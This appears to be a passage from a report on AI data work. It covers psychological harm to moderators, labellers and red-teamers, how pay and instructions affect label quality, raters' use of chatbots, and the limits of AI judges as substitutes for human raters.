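Some people who read or watch violent and sexual material for a living develop depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and many more report distress. Nobody knows how common these problems are among people who rate AI outputs. Nearly all the measurements come from social media moderators, few studies have a comparison group, and questionnaires give far higher rates of PTSD than clinical interviews do.

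### Why people have to see this material

To stop a chatbot from describing child abuse, a developer needs a program that recognises such descriptions. The program learns from examples that people have read and labelled. The developer can then use it to remove harmful text from training data and to catch harmful answers before users see them. Safety training also exposes raters to harmful text, because they have to read a model's replies to a request about suicide or torture and choose the better one.

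What data workers see depends on the job. Social media moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift, with abuse and violence mixed in with ordinary spam. A labeller helping to build a filter may get text that the developer chose because it is harmful, and has to read enough of it to pick the right category.

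Red-teamers help create the harmful material they read, because their job is to provoke models into producing it so that developers can fix the weakness. Ordinary raters mostly read about things like recipes and spreadsheets, but a project that uses real conversations can include a disturbing one without warning.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

The best-documented labelling project of this kind began in November 2021, when OpenAI started sending text to Sama's office in Nairobi. Perrigo (2023) investigated it for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI had signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama divided about three dozen workers into teams, one for each subject.

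Three of the workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker would have less than three minutes for each passage at 200 a shift, and nearly eight minutes at 70.

Labellers couldn't always skim. One asked OpenAI how to classify a story in which a character is raped and later seems to respond willingly. The labeller could only have noticed the problem by reading through the assault. The documents contain no reply from OpenAI.

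All four Sama workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading a passage about bestiality. Perrigo reported that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, of which the workers received at most $2. Junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit.

All four workers said Sama's counselling sessions were unhelpful and rare because of pressure to be productive. Two said Sama had offered them only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama replied that workers could have individual or group sessions with licensed therapists at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that Sama offered individual counselling, limited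 workers' exposure to explicit content and let them opt out without penalty.

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the project began. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication, that it had never wanted such images and that it hadn't opened them. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early. Most of the text labellers moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One told Perrigo that the workers had objected to the cancellation because the job supported their families.

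Four interviews are too few to show how many of the three dozen workers suffered lasting harm. The documents establish what Sama asked the workers to read and what it paid them, and OpenAI confirmed that their labels contributed to a filter in ChatGPT.

### Women labelling abuse in India

Women in India also label abusive material for AI companies, according to an investigation the Guardian published in February 2026. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI*, a digest of reporting by the Guardian, the BBC and Business Insider, reports that they watch about 800 videos a day, many showing pornography, sexual assault, child abuse or other violence. In an eight-hour shift, that would leave 36 seconds for each video.

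Women make up at least half of this workforce, according to the Guardian. Online advertisements promise flexible jobs that need little training, so an applicant may not know what she will be watching. The same jobs can involve marking a chatbot's answers as helpful or rambling. A survey that counted all these women as "data annotators" would therefore combine people with very different exposure to disturbing material.

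### How common is the harm?

One of the most widely quoted figures comes from a survey by Equidem, a labour rights organisation, cited in Du and Okolo (2025), *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*. The 76 workers surveyed in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya reported 60 incidents of psychological harm, including anxiety, panic attacks, PTSD and dependence on drugs or alcohol. One person can report several incidents, so this doesn't mean that 79% of the workers were harmed. If everyone affected had reported three incidents, the 60 would involve 20 people, or 26%.

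Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) is based on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in four countries, so the 76 may be a subgroup. The incidents are workers' own accounts rather than clinical diagnoses, and Equidem had no comparison group. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI said it had investigated the claims and found no evidence for them. The interviews show what kinds of harm workers describe, but not how common those harms are across the industry.

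The most alarming figure comes from the Kenyan lawsuit against Meta and Sama. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 of the 185 former Facebook moderators in the case. In reports that reached the court in December 2024, he classed 81% of them as having severe PTSD. A doctor's assessment is better evidence than a questionnaire, but people who believe a job has injured them are more likely to sue over it and to volunteer for an assessment. Kanyanya also did not compare the moderators with Nairobi workers who had lost other jobs. The 81% is therefore weak evidence about moderators in general.

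Spence and DeMarco avoided some of this selection by surveying a single company that moderates content in the entertainment industry. Of its roughly 200 moderators, 160 answered. The survey used CORE-10, a ten-question measure of distress over the previous week, scored from 0 to 40. About 24% of the moderators scored in the moderate-to-severe range. The survey had no comparison group, but in an earlier study 17% of students scored that high. The moderators averaged 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a sample of the general population.

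In an earlier, anonymous online survey, the same researchers found a moderate-to-severe share of 34.6%. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) cites that research for a figure of 93.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the original researchers' own account, so the lower figure is safer to use.

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, provide the most informative comparison. They first surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On a standard questionnaire, 43 scored above the threshold for probable PTSD, which is 26% of the whole group, or 48% of the 90 who reported a traumatic event that could qualify for the diagnosis. The paper at one point mistakenly describes the 48% as a share of the whole sample.

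In a second study, trained interviewers assessed 19 moderators in the Seattle area and 26 people there who labelled ordinary data or worked in technical support.

| | Moderators (19) | Labellers and support workers (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 5 (26%) | 4 (15%) |
| Current PTSD, interview | 1 (5%) | 0 |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 8 (42%) | 8 (31%) |
| Current mood disorder, interview | 3 (16%) | 0 |
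| Past major depression, interview | 11 (58%) | 7 (27%) |
| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 2 (11%) | 10 (38%) |

The questionnaire flagged five moderators for PTSD, and the interviewers diagnosed one. The questionnaire also flagged four people whose jobs weren't supposed to involve disturbing material. Part of the 26% in the international survey may therefore reflect stress from other causes, or a threshold that catches too many people. But the interviews covered so few moderators that the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 26%.

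Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times as likely as the other participants to have a current mood disorder, but only three moderators had one, compared with none of the others. If three cases were scattered at random among the 45 participants, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time. The difference had disappeared at a second interview three months later. The difference in past depression involves more people, but nobody assessed the moderators before they started the job, and some may already have been depressed.

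The second group is also the closest in these studies to a sample of ordinary raters. None of the 26 had PTSD or a current mood disorder at the first interview, which is mildly reassuring. But over half earned more than $90,000 a year, so their results are a poor guide to the mental health of labellers in Nairobi.

### People who provoke harmful output

Red-teamers may face a risk that moderators don't. Pendse and colleagues point out that a moderator judges what someone else has made, while a red-teamer may have to think like a white supremacist to find out whether a model will write racist propaganda. When an attack works, the red-teamer has to document the result and try again. In interviews and press accounts, red-teamers have described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, even though they knew they were talking to a machine.

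Experiments in virtual reality make this reaction more plausible. In one, participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner whenever she answered a question wrongly. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. They also showed signs of stress, though weaker ones, when she communicated only by text, a setup closer to a red-teamer's work. The experiment measured stress during a short session, so it can't show whether months of red-teaming cause lasting illness.

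Red-teamers who took part in an Anthropic study felt positively about their tasks. They may have faced milder material than the people who described nightmares, or had more choice about what to try. Pendse and colleagues make a reasonable case for precautions, but they don't estimate how many red-teamers need help.

### Strain from the job itself

Removing disturbing material wouldn't remove all the distress. In both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples, moderators and other workers who had a lower opinion of their workplace's support for wellbeing had more severe depression. Depressed people may also judge their employer more harshly, so the link could run in either direction.

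Job insecurity causes strain that a wellness session about disturbing videos would not relieve. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), Lilian, a former moderator for an American outsourcing company in Nairobi, says her employer repeatedly put her "on the bench" for months at a time. She had no stable income, didn't know when work would resume, and struggled to pay for rent and food.

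Targets and monitoring also put pressure on workers. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency, describes software that assigns tasks, tracks speed and checks accuracy in real time. The software can send one person a long run of disturbing items, or leave no time to recover between them. Workers who can't see how it makes these decisions may also feel powerless.

Confidentiality agreements can cut workers off from the people who would normally support them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who describes the agreements at European moderation companies as "really NDAs disguised as work contracts". *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025), a review of ways to support moderators, names such agreements as a possible cause of isolation.

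In Gauthier and colleagues' international survey, moderators who had discussed their job with fewer people had more severe PTSD and depression symptoms. The link didn't appear in the smaller American sample. Secrecy may make symptoms worse, but people who feel ill may also withdraw and talk less, even if their contract lets them discuss the work.

Workers may also be training the systems that will replace them. According to UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, moderators train AI systems and review the systems' mistakes, but still have to identify the most disturbing content. TikTok said in 2024 that automated technology removed 80% of the content that broke its rules. TBIJ (2025), a British investigative news organisation, reported that more than 100 of TikTok's British safety jobs were at risk by November 2024. Labellers face similar uncertainty because developers are dropping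 people who do basic classification in favour of specialists, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). None of the surveys above measured how much distress the fear of being replaced causes.

### Do the protections work?

UNI Global Union's *Tech Workers Rising* calls for strict limits on how long people spend viewing harmful content. The evidence on exposure is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. But the survey relied on moderators' own judgment of what was distressing. Someone who is already depressed may find more of the same posts distressing, and so report more exposure.

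Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and the number of hours a day moderators spent on disturbing content. Most of the moderators spent about four hours or less, so the study included few people with very long exposure to compare. The result gives little reason to expect that cutting three hours to two would help, and it doesn't suggest that eight hours would be safe. Neither study assigned people to different limits, which would be the best way to test whether limits reduce harm.

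Blurring and greyscale have better evidence because researchers have tested them in experiments. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. In one, blurring images or removing their colour led to more positive emotions without making moderation less accurate. In another, distress fell further when people could reveal parts of a blurred image as needed. For videos, a cartoon effect seemed to reduce negative feelings. These studies measured how people felt around the time of the task, so they don't show whether the filters prevent PTSD.

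Text is harder to soften, because the harm comes from its meaning. Park and colleagues tried hiding the targets of hateful comments and rewriting offensive phrases in milder language. Eighty people, divided into four groups, acted as moderators for a fictional news site and judged 100 comments. Participants praised the system in interviews, but those who used it were no less tired or upset afterwards than those who read the original comments. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large benefit.

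The milder wording didn't reduce accuracy at finding hate speech, but participants rated the comments as less severe. In AI training, this would be a serious drawback for a developer who wants to measure severity and who might mistake ratings of the rewritten text for ratings of the original. The developer could avoid this by letting raters see the original before they give a final score, though that would bring back some of their exposure to hate speech.

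The right to refuse a task has been tested much less. OSHwiki recommends that workers be able to skip or reassign disturbing items without penalty. But the penalty can be built into the pay, as it was at Sama, where the explicit-content bonus made up about 29% of a junior labeller's pay before commission. If opting out meant losing the bonus, a worker would have to choose between protecting her health and keeping that income. Raters on piece rates have a similar problem because they lose the fee for any task they skip.

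Some evidence suggests that counselling helps, but the studies have serious weaknesses. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering) but were no less distressed overall. People often seek help because they are distressed, so comparing users with non-users can hide a real benefit. About 40% of all the moderators surveyed thought the service had improved their mental health.

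It probably matters that counselling is independent of the employer. Almost a third of the moderators in that survey were at least somewhat concerned about confidentiality, and they were more distressed than the rest. Workers who fear that a manager will hear about a session may attend but say little. OSHwiki recommends keeping counselling separate from performance reviews and disciplinary procedures, and continuing it after a contract ends. Otherwise, contractors whose symptoms appear only after the project has finished would have no counsellor to call.

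The longest study of a support programme comes from TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs moderators. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 of its staff, who attended stress-management sessions during paid working time. Average secondary trauma scores hardly changed, from 21.1 in the first three months of employment to 21.2 after about 14 months, on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose by about one point.

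The company presents the stable scores as encouraging, but only 131 people had results at the last stage. Those 131 had started with a lower average trauma score (20.2) than the other 180 (about 21.8). Some of the missing people had joined too late for a third survey, but others may have left because of the work. TaskUs employees carried out the study, and the company also tests job applicants for psychological resilience. Because there was no control group, nobody can tell whether the programme, the screening or the departures kept the average steady.

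Savio and colleagues argue that withholding support from a control group would be unethical, and suggest comparing two programmes instead. A company could also introduce a new programme in different offices at different times. Either approach would give researchers a fair comparison while providing support to everyone.

Self-employed raters have the weakest legal protection. According to OSHwiki, EU workplace safety law generally covers only employees, so freelance raters are responsible for their own health and safety. They may also be unable to get psychological harm recognised as a work injury for social security purposes.

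### Lawsuits over psychological harm

Courts have to decide whether a job injured particular people, which can't be established from a survey. Spence and DeMarco note that a Spanish court has ruled that a moderator's mental health condition was work-related. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), a case report by doctors in Barcelona, describes a moderator with PTSD. One case shows that PTSD can follow this kind of work, but not how often it does.

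Du and Okolo describe a Kenyan ruling that the former Facebook moderators could sue Meta over their mass dismissal. The moderators also alleged exploitation and worsening mental health. The ruling established that Kenyan courts could hear the claims, but did not decide whether Meta had caused the moderators' illnesses.

Meta also faced lawsuits in Ghana as of October 2025. Moderators there, who had worked for the outsourcing company Majorel, alleged that they had to live in cramped quarters and watch murders, extreme violence and abuse. One former moderator said he had read up to 700 violent or sexually explicit texts a day and had lost his family because of the effects.

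In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a class action by content moderators, so no court decided whether the work had caused their symptoms. In January 2025, contractors who did AI training work sued Scale AI in a federal court in California, alleging that the company had them write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support. Scale AI replied that it warns contractors about sensitive material and lets them opt out.

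## Do better pay and conditions produce better data?

Clear instructions make data workers more accurate, and in one experiment they helped much more than a bonus for accuracy did. In short experiments, paying people more for a task they have already accepted barely changes how well they do it, although a higher advertised wage attracts more productive people. The effects of time targets, fatigue and turnover are less certain, because most of the evidence comes from workers' and managers' accounts.

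### Clear rules and a £3 bonus

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, recruited 307 people through Prolific, a website that offers paid online tasks. Each person looked at the same 100 photographs of building entrances and labelled each entrance as barrier-free for a wheelchair user or not. The researchers randomly assigned one of three sets of instructions:

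- **Rules:** the entrance must have no steps, though a doorstep or kerb of up to 2 cm is acceptable. A ramp must be safe and easy to use, and must have a handrail.
- **Incomplete rules:** these allowed a "small" doorstep without giving a height and did not mention handrails.
- **Standard:** a single sentence said that wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help.

About half of the participants could also earn a bonus. The researchers picked ten of their answers at random and paid an extra £3 if at least eight were correct.

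| Group | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | Not given |
| Rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus, all instructions | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus, all instructions | 80.1% | 3.14 |
| Rules and bonus | 86.7% | 3.4 |

People with the full rules gave 14% more correct answers than people with the standard. Laux and colleagues put the bonus's effect at 3%, though it is 2.4% by their figures. The group with both rules and a bonus was the slowest, and its accuracy is reported as 87.5% in the paper's abstract but 86.7% in the results section.

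The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for people who had the full rules. Spending longer on an image was also linked to greater accuracy mainly in that group. This makes sense because someone who doesn't know that a ramp needs a handrail won't learn it by looking longer at the photograph.

The answer key weakens the comparison of instructions, because one of the researchers made it by following the full rules. A rater given only the one-sentence standard who accepted a gentle ramp without a handrail was therefore marked wrong under a rule they had never seen. On entrances that the key classed as not barrier-free, accuracy was 60% with the standard and 76% with the rules. Laux and colleagues reply that the rules came from German building codes and that people who had them still made mistakes. This defence is reasonable if a developer wants everyone to apply one policy.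 But the experiment shows how well people applied the researchers' definition, so it would be a poor guide to a task that asks for opinions.

The paper is also unclear about base pay. Participants read that they would earn £4.50 per hour, but the description of the procedure says they received £4.50 for the study. Labelling took 4.68 minutes on average. If £4.50 was the hourly rate, people earned 35p for the labelling, and the bonus was worth more than eight times as much. If it was the fee for the study, they earned nearly £58 an hour for the labelling. The paper says the bonus added two-thirds to base pay, which fits the second reading. People paid that much may already have been trying hard, which would leave little for the bonus to improve.

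The experiment tested a reward for accuracy, so it can't show what a higher wage would do. The participants labelled simple images for about five minutes, with no hourly target and no job to lose. A rater who compares long chatbot answers all day for a living works under very different conditions.

### More money for the same task

In 2009, Mason and Watts ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them further. However, paying by quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

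Two later studies on Mechanical Turk also found no simple link between pay and quality. In *Crowd IQ* (2012), Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues gave workers an IQ questionnaire and found that scores didn't rise steadily with pay. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a performance bonus alone didn't affect quality or effort. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort improved if the bonus went up for the second task and worsened if it went down.

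A pay cut may therefore do more harm than a wage that was low from the start. If the same is true of hourly pay, the Mercor contractors who went from $21 an hour on Musen to $16 on Nova may have worked less carefully than newcomers who started at $16. Nobody has published a test of this.

Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, separated the effect of paying people more from the effect of attracting different people. He hired 3,030 Prolific workers to type sentences for five minutes. Most could choose between 3 cents per correct sentence and a fixed wage, which he set at random between $1.20 and $21 an hour. Just before the task began, he unexpectedly raised the wage to $21 for some of those who had accepted a lower fixed wage.

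The surprise raise made no meaningful difference to their output. The original offer did affect output, because it influenced who accepted. Among people who ended up earning $21, those who had accepted $3 or less produced $4.62 worth of correct sentences an hour, with each sentence valued at 3 cents, while those who had accepted $10.80 or more produced $6.56 worth. The pattern remained after Herbst adjusted for demographics and work experience, so an employer couldn't easily have picked out the better typists from their profiles.

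A vendor that raises its advertised wage may therefore get better raters, even if its current raters' work doesn't improve. Five minutes is too short to show whether good raters stay longer when they are paid more.

Herbst also found that people on a fixed wage produced 8.7% less than they would have at the piece rate. This doesn't mean that vendors should pay raters by the task, because Herbst could check every sentence and paid only for correct ones. A vendor usually can't check whether a rater really preferred answer A, and a rater paid a fixed fee per comparison earns more by clicking faster.

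### Targets, fatigue and turnover

For *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) spent 160 hours observing work at two data-labelling centres in India. Staff recorded how many tasks they finished each hour. One team leader told them they could go to lunch only if they had completed 25. On a mapping project, workers tried the task and decided that 50 an hour was realistic, but the client wanted 60 to 70. That would have cut the time for each task from 72 seconds to 51 to 60 seconds.

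A senior manager said that clients overlook fatigue, and that workers might reach a certain number in a one-hour trial but can't keep up that pace all day for weeks. James cites research that supports this point, in which long sessions without breaks tired people and made their answers more variable.

The researchers also saw how accuracy scores could distort the data. One worker, Teju, had to decide whether two products matched but couldn't tell whether one of them was a film or a game. Her colleagues weren't sure either, and one advised her to skip the question because a lower accuracy score would get them called to a meeting and lectured.

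When workers skip hard items, a dataset can look more accurate while losing its most informative cases. Suppose workers get 99% of 90 easy items right and 60% of ten hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 95%. If they skip the hard items, accuracy rises to 99%, but the client gets no labels for the cases that a model is also likely to find difficult.

Staff often turned their screens towards a neighbour to ask for advice, which helped them with blurry video and unfamiliar products, but the centres recorded each answer as one person's work. A rating project that counted such answers as independent would overestimate how much evidence it had.

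For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 data workers in India, as well as managers and engineers in several countries. Workers said that companies raised targets as soon as most people could meet them. One worker's target went from 30 images to 40, 50 and then 65. Another had the same target whether the task was marking every part of an image or much simpler labelling. Companies sometimes skipped the training for a new project to finish it sooner.

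Managers said that workers typically stayed for 12 to 18 months. Initial training usually took two weeks, or 3–4% of that time, so replacing people on simple tasks is fairly cheap. But when workers leave, the company also loses what they learned on the job. One worker, for example, found that he made fewer mistakes if he looked through a whole folder of images before labelling the first. Laux and colleagues found that people with labelling experience had an advantage of only about 2%, but the task in that study left little to learn.

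These accounts show how pressure could damage data, but neither Indian study measured how many errors it caused. Vendors also catch many mistakes before delivery. Wang and colleagues describe three rounds of checks, after which accuracy was usually around 98%. The vendor may then pay to correct errors caused by bad conditions without the client noticing. Checks offer less protection for opinions about chatbots, because a hurried preference is harder to spot than a badly drawn box around a pedestrian.

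The effect of giving people work they don't understand is better documented. In Freitag and colleagues' study, crowdworkers ranked translation systems very differently from professionals. A vendor that sends tasks to whoever is free risks the same problem, and raters paid per task lose money if they decline the ones they don't understand. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that workers who find a task ambiguous tend to guess what the client wants, because they assume the client knows best.

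### Penalties for disagreeing

Penalties can make people more accurate when a question has a right answer. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises an experiment by Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen, who tested several incentives for Mechanical Turk workers. Workers averaged 2.08 correct answers without a special incentive. A penalty for disagreeing with other workers raised the average by almost half an answer, while social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect.

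The same penalty is a bad idea when the developer wants opinions. *CrossNews-UA* (2025) describes a project that used majority votes to check people's judgements of how similar two news stories were. It paid $0.26 for an accepted answer and $0.15 for a rejected one with a valid comment. Someone who honestly disagreed with the majority could therefore lose 11 cents, or about six minutes' pay at Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour. This was more generous than paying nothing for rejected work, and workers could appeal.

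If a developer used such a rule for the fever answer that 60 parents found reassuring and 40 found frightening, those 40 would have a reason to hide their reaction. Kappa would rise because more parents gave the same rating, but the ratings would be less valid.

Vendors can avoid some of this by checking raters' answers against known answers instead of against each other's. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Prolific workers made nine comparisons of chatbot answers, two of which were hidden tests. People who passed both tests were more accurate on the other seven. But the researchers had chosen those seven because a reward model was more than 90% sure which answer was better. The result therefore supports using hidden tests to find careless raters, but it provides little evidence about who is good at close calls.

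### Raters who use AI

A rater who wants to work faster can ask a chatbot for the answer. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise text. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, point out that summarising isn't typical of survey work. In the summer of 2025, they gave people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk the same five-minute survey about drones and recorded typing, pasting and switching browser tabs. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, but each group had only about 50 people and they couldn't confirm their suspicions.

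The best evidence on how often online study participants use ChatGPT comes from their chat histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users with records of their work on Prolific. Of these users, 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions. The researchers detected no increase in the rate of assisted submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

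The true rate could be higher, because most of these people also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could be lower across Prolific as a whole, because the sample included only regular ChatGPT users. The rate might also be different for a commercial rating project, since most of the work was for academic research.

The effect of raters relying on a chatbot depends on their share of the ratings. Suppose two models are equally good, but these raters always choose the one with longer answers. That model's win rate will be 50.5% if they supply 1% of the ratings and 70% if they supply 40%.

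Participants had little financial reason to be honest, because researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions. These included all 60 for which Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that the instructions banned AI and that the researchers had made a payment decision. AI use was also more common in studies that paid more and took longer, so higher fees alone may not discourage it.

Existing checks miss much of this. About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, but Prolific's optional detector covers only open-ended answers. Other checks look for software that completes a task without a person. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants and 17% of AI agents passed a video check. Someone who watches the video and then copies an answer from ChatGPT would also pass. Screen captures like Outlier's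 could reveal a chatbot open on the rater's screen, but not one on their phone.

Stricter checks can also backfire. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, response quality fell. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers said they had seen AI-written answers from crowdworkers. Their most common clue was a writing style that resembled AI, and some had rejected the work or blocked the worker. A worker who naturally writes that way could lose pay despite doing nothing wrong. Sehgal and colleagues instead recommend combining signs of poor quality across many tasks, which makes sense because a few people cause most of the problem.

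### The cost of a correct label

A developer can compare pay and instructions by working out the cost of each correct label:

cost per correct label = hourly cost / correct labels per hour

The table applies this to Laux and colleagues' results, assuming labelling costs £15 an hour before any bonus. The last column shows the number of wrong labels per 1,000 correct ones.

| Group | Correct labels per hour | Cost per 1,000 correct | Wrong labels per 1,000 correct |
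|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,053 | £14.24 | 335 |
| Rules | 1,045 | £14.36 | 168 |
| No bonus | 1,140 | £13.16 | 279 |
| Bonus | 918 | £16.33 | 248 |
| Rules and bonus | 918 | £16.34 | 153 |

Full rules add only 12p per 1,000 correct labels and halve the number of wrong ones, but this excludes the cost of writing the rules. If writing them costs £500, that adds £5 per 1,000 labels in a project of 100,000 labels, or 50p in a project of a million.

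The bonus is much more expensive because it slows people down and the developer also has to pay it. If everyone in the group with rules and a bonus was right 86.7% of the time, about 86% of them would have earned the £3. That adds about £30 per 1,000 correct labels, for a total of £46. A smaller bonus might work as well, but the experiment tested only one amount.

How much a general raise adds to a developer's costs depends on the share of the developer's money that reaches workers. If Sama had doubled its labellers' top take-home pay of $2 an hour and passed on only the extra $2, OpenAI's hourly price would have risen 16%, from $12.50 to $14.50. OpenAI would still have paid the same per correct label if workers had produced 16% more correct labels an hour, for example by getting 93 out of 100 right instead of 80.

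At a vendor like Mercor, which pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, doubling a $20 wage would raise a $30 price to $50. The same person would then need to produce 133 correct labels an hour, which would be possible only by also working faster. If a vendor instead adds a fixed percentage to wages, doubling pay would double the price, and Sama's price would have risen to $25.

Herbst's results roughly suggest that doubling the wage offered would attract people who are about 7% more productive on average. In the Sama example, that gain would cover less than half of the extra cost, so each correct label would cost about 9% more. The estimate comes from five minutes of typing, and it leaves out any savings from fewer wrong labels or from experienced workers staying longer.

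## Can AI judges replace human raters?

AI judges can do most of the rating when a written checklist defines a good answer. They are less dependable when quality depends on professional opinion, or when the model they judge is as capable as they are. In those cases, a developer still needs people to rate a sample of the answers. If the judge is no better than the model it is judging, using it can at best halve the number of human ratings needed.

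### Setting up a judge

A developer writes a prompt that contains instructions, the user's request, the two answers and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". Lee and colleagues measured how strong the judge's preference was from the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next word. They ran each comparison again with the answers swapped and averaged the two results. If a judge gives fever answer A a 70% chance of being better when it comes first but only 40% when it comes second, the average is 55%, which is a slight preference rather than the clear one suggested by the first run alone.

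When an AI judge was asked to explain its reasoning before choosing between summaries, its agreement with people's choices rose from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding eight worked examples to detailed instructions cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. The size of the judge mattered more. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with people 78.0% of the time, and the smallest 62.7%.

Badly chosen examples in a judge's prompt can also distort a benchmark. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested judges on answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples showed an accepted answer, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which raised a model's measured accuracy by up to 26.8 percentage points. Examples skewed towards rejection had no such effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge still made mistakes on individual answers.

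A judge can also score one answer at a time. This is practical for evaluating many models, because comparing every pair of 100 models would take 4,950 match-ups. But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that single scores may miss subtle differences and may shift when the developer changes the judge.

With a rubric, the judge marks each criterion separately. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric has hard rules, such as exactly five artifacts from different cultures, and looser principles, such as engaging language. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes newer judges that also run their own checks. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, for example, could run Python but no other programming language, and it had no internet access. For reasons like these, OpenAI marked 12 of the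 220 public tasks as ungradable.

### Why agreement is a weak test

To check an AI judge, a developer has people rate some of the same answers and measures how often they agree with it. A method by Unell and colleagues needed, on average, 32.5% fewer human ratings for this than choosing answers at random. Other AI models first score all the answers. A program then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them overall. People rate only that subset.

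A judge can agree with the correct answers most of the time and still rank models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the order can even reverse completely. Suppose a developer has no answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions and uses a judge's answers instead. The judge gets 80 right. Models A and B get the same 80 right, plus some that the judge gets wrong:

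| | Correct answers | Answers that match the judge's |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 |

An AI judge can underrate a better model, because the model loses a point each time it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in practice. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU's questions correctly, but using its answers as the key badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models.

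A judge that agrees with human raters 90% of the time can still rank models wrongly. Its average score could be 10 points too high for one model and 10 points too low for another. Without further assumptions, a developer could rely on the ranking only if the models' true scores were more than 20 points apart.

Agreement with human raters is also a poor guide to a judge's quality when the raters are wrong or divided. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed factual errors, and an AI judge that caught those errors would have agreed with the crowdworkers less. If raters split 60 to 40 on an answer, no single verdict can match more than 60% of them, and UPHELD's judges did worse on the items that divided its raters.

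Labels described as human may not all come from people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored only 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Much of the reported agreement was therefore between models.

### Factual checks and expert opinion

Four studies measured how often a judge agreed with people and how often people agreed with each other:

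| What they judged | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
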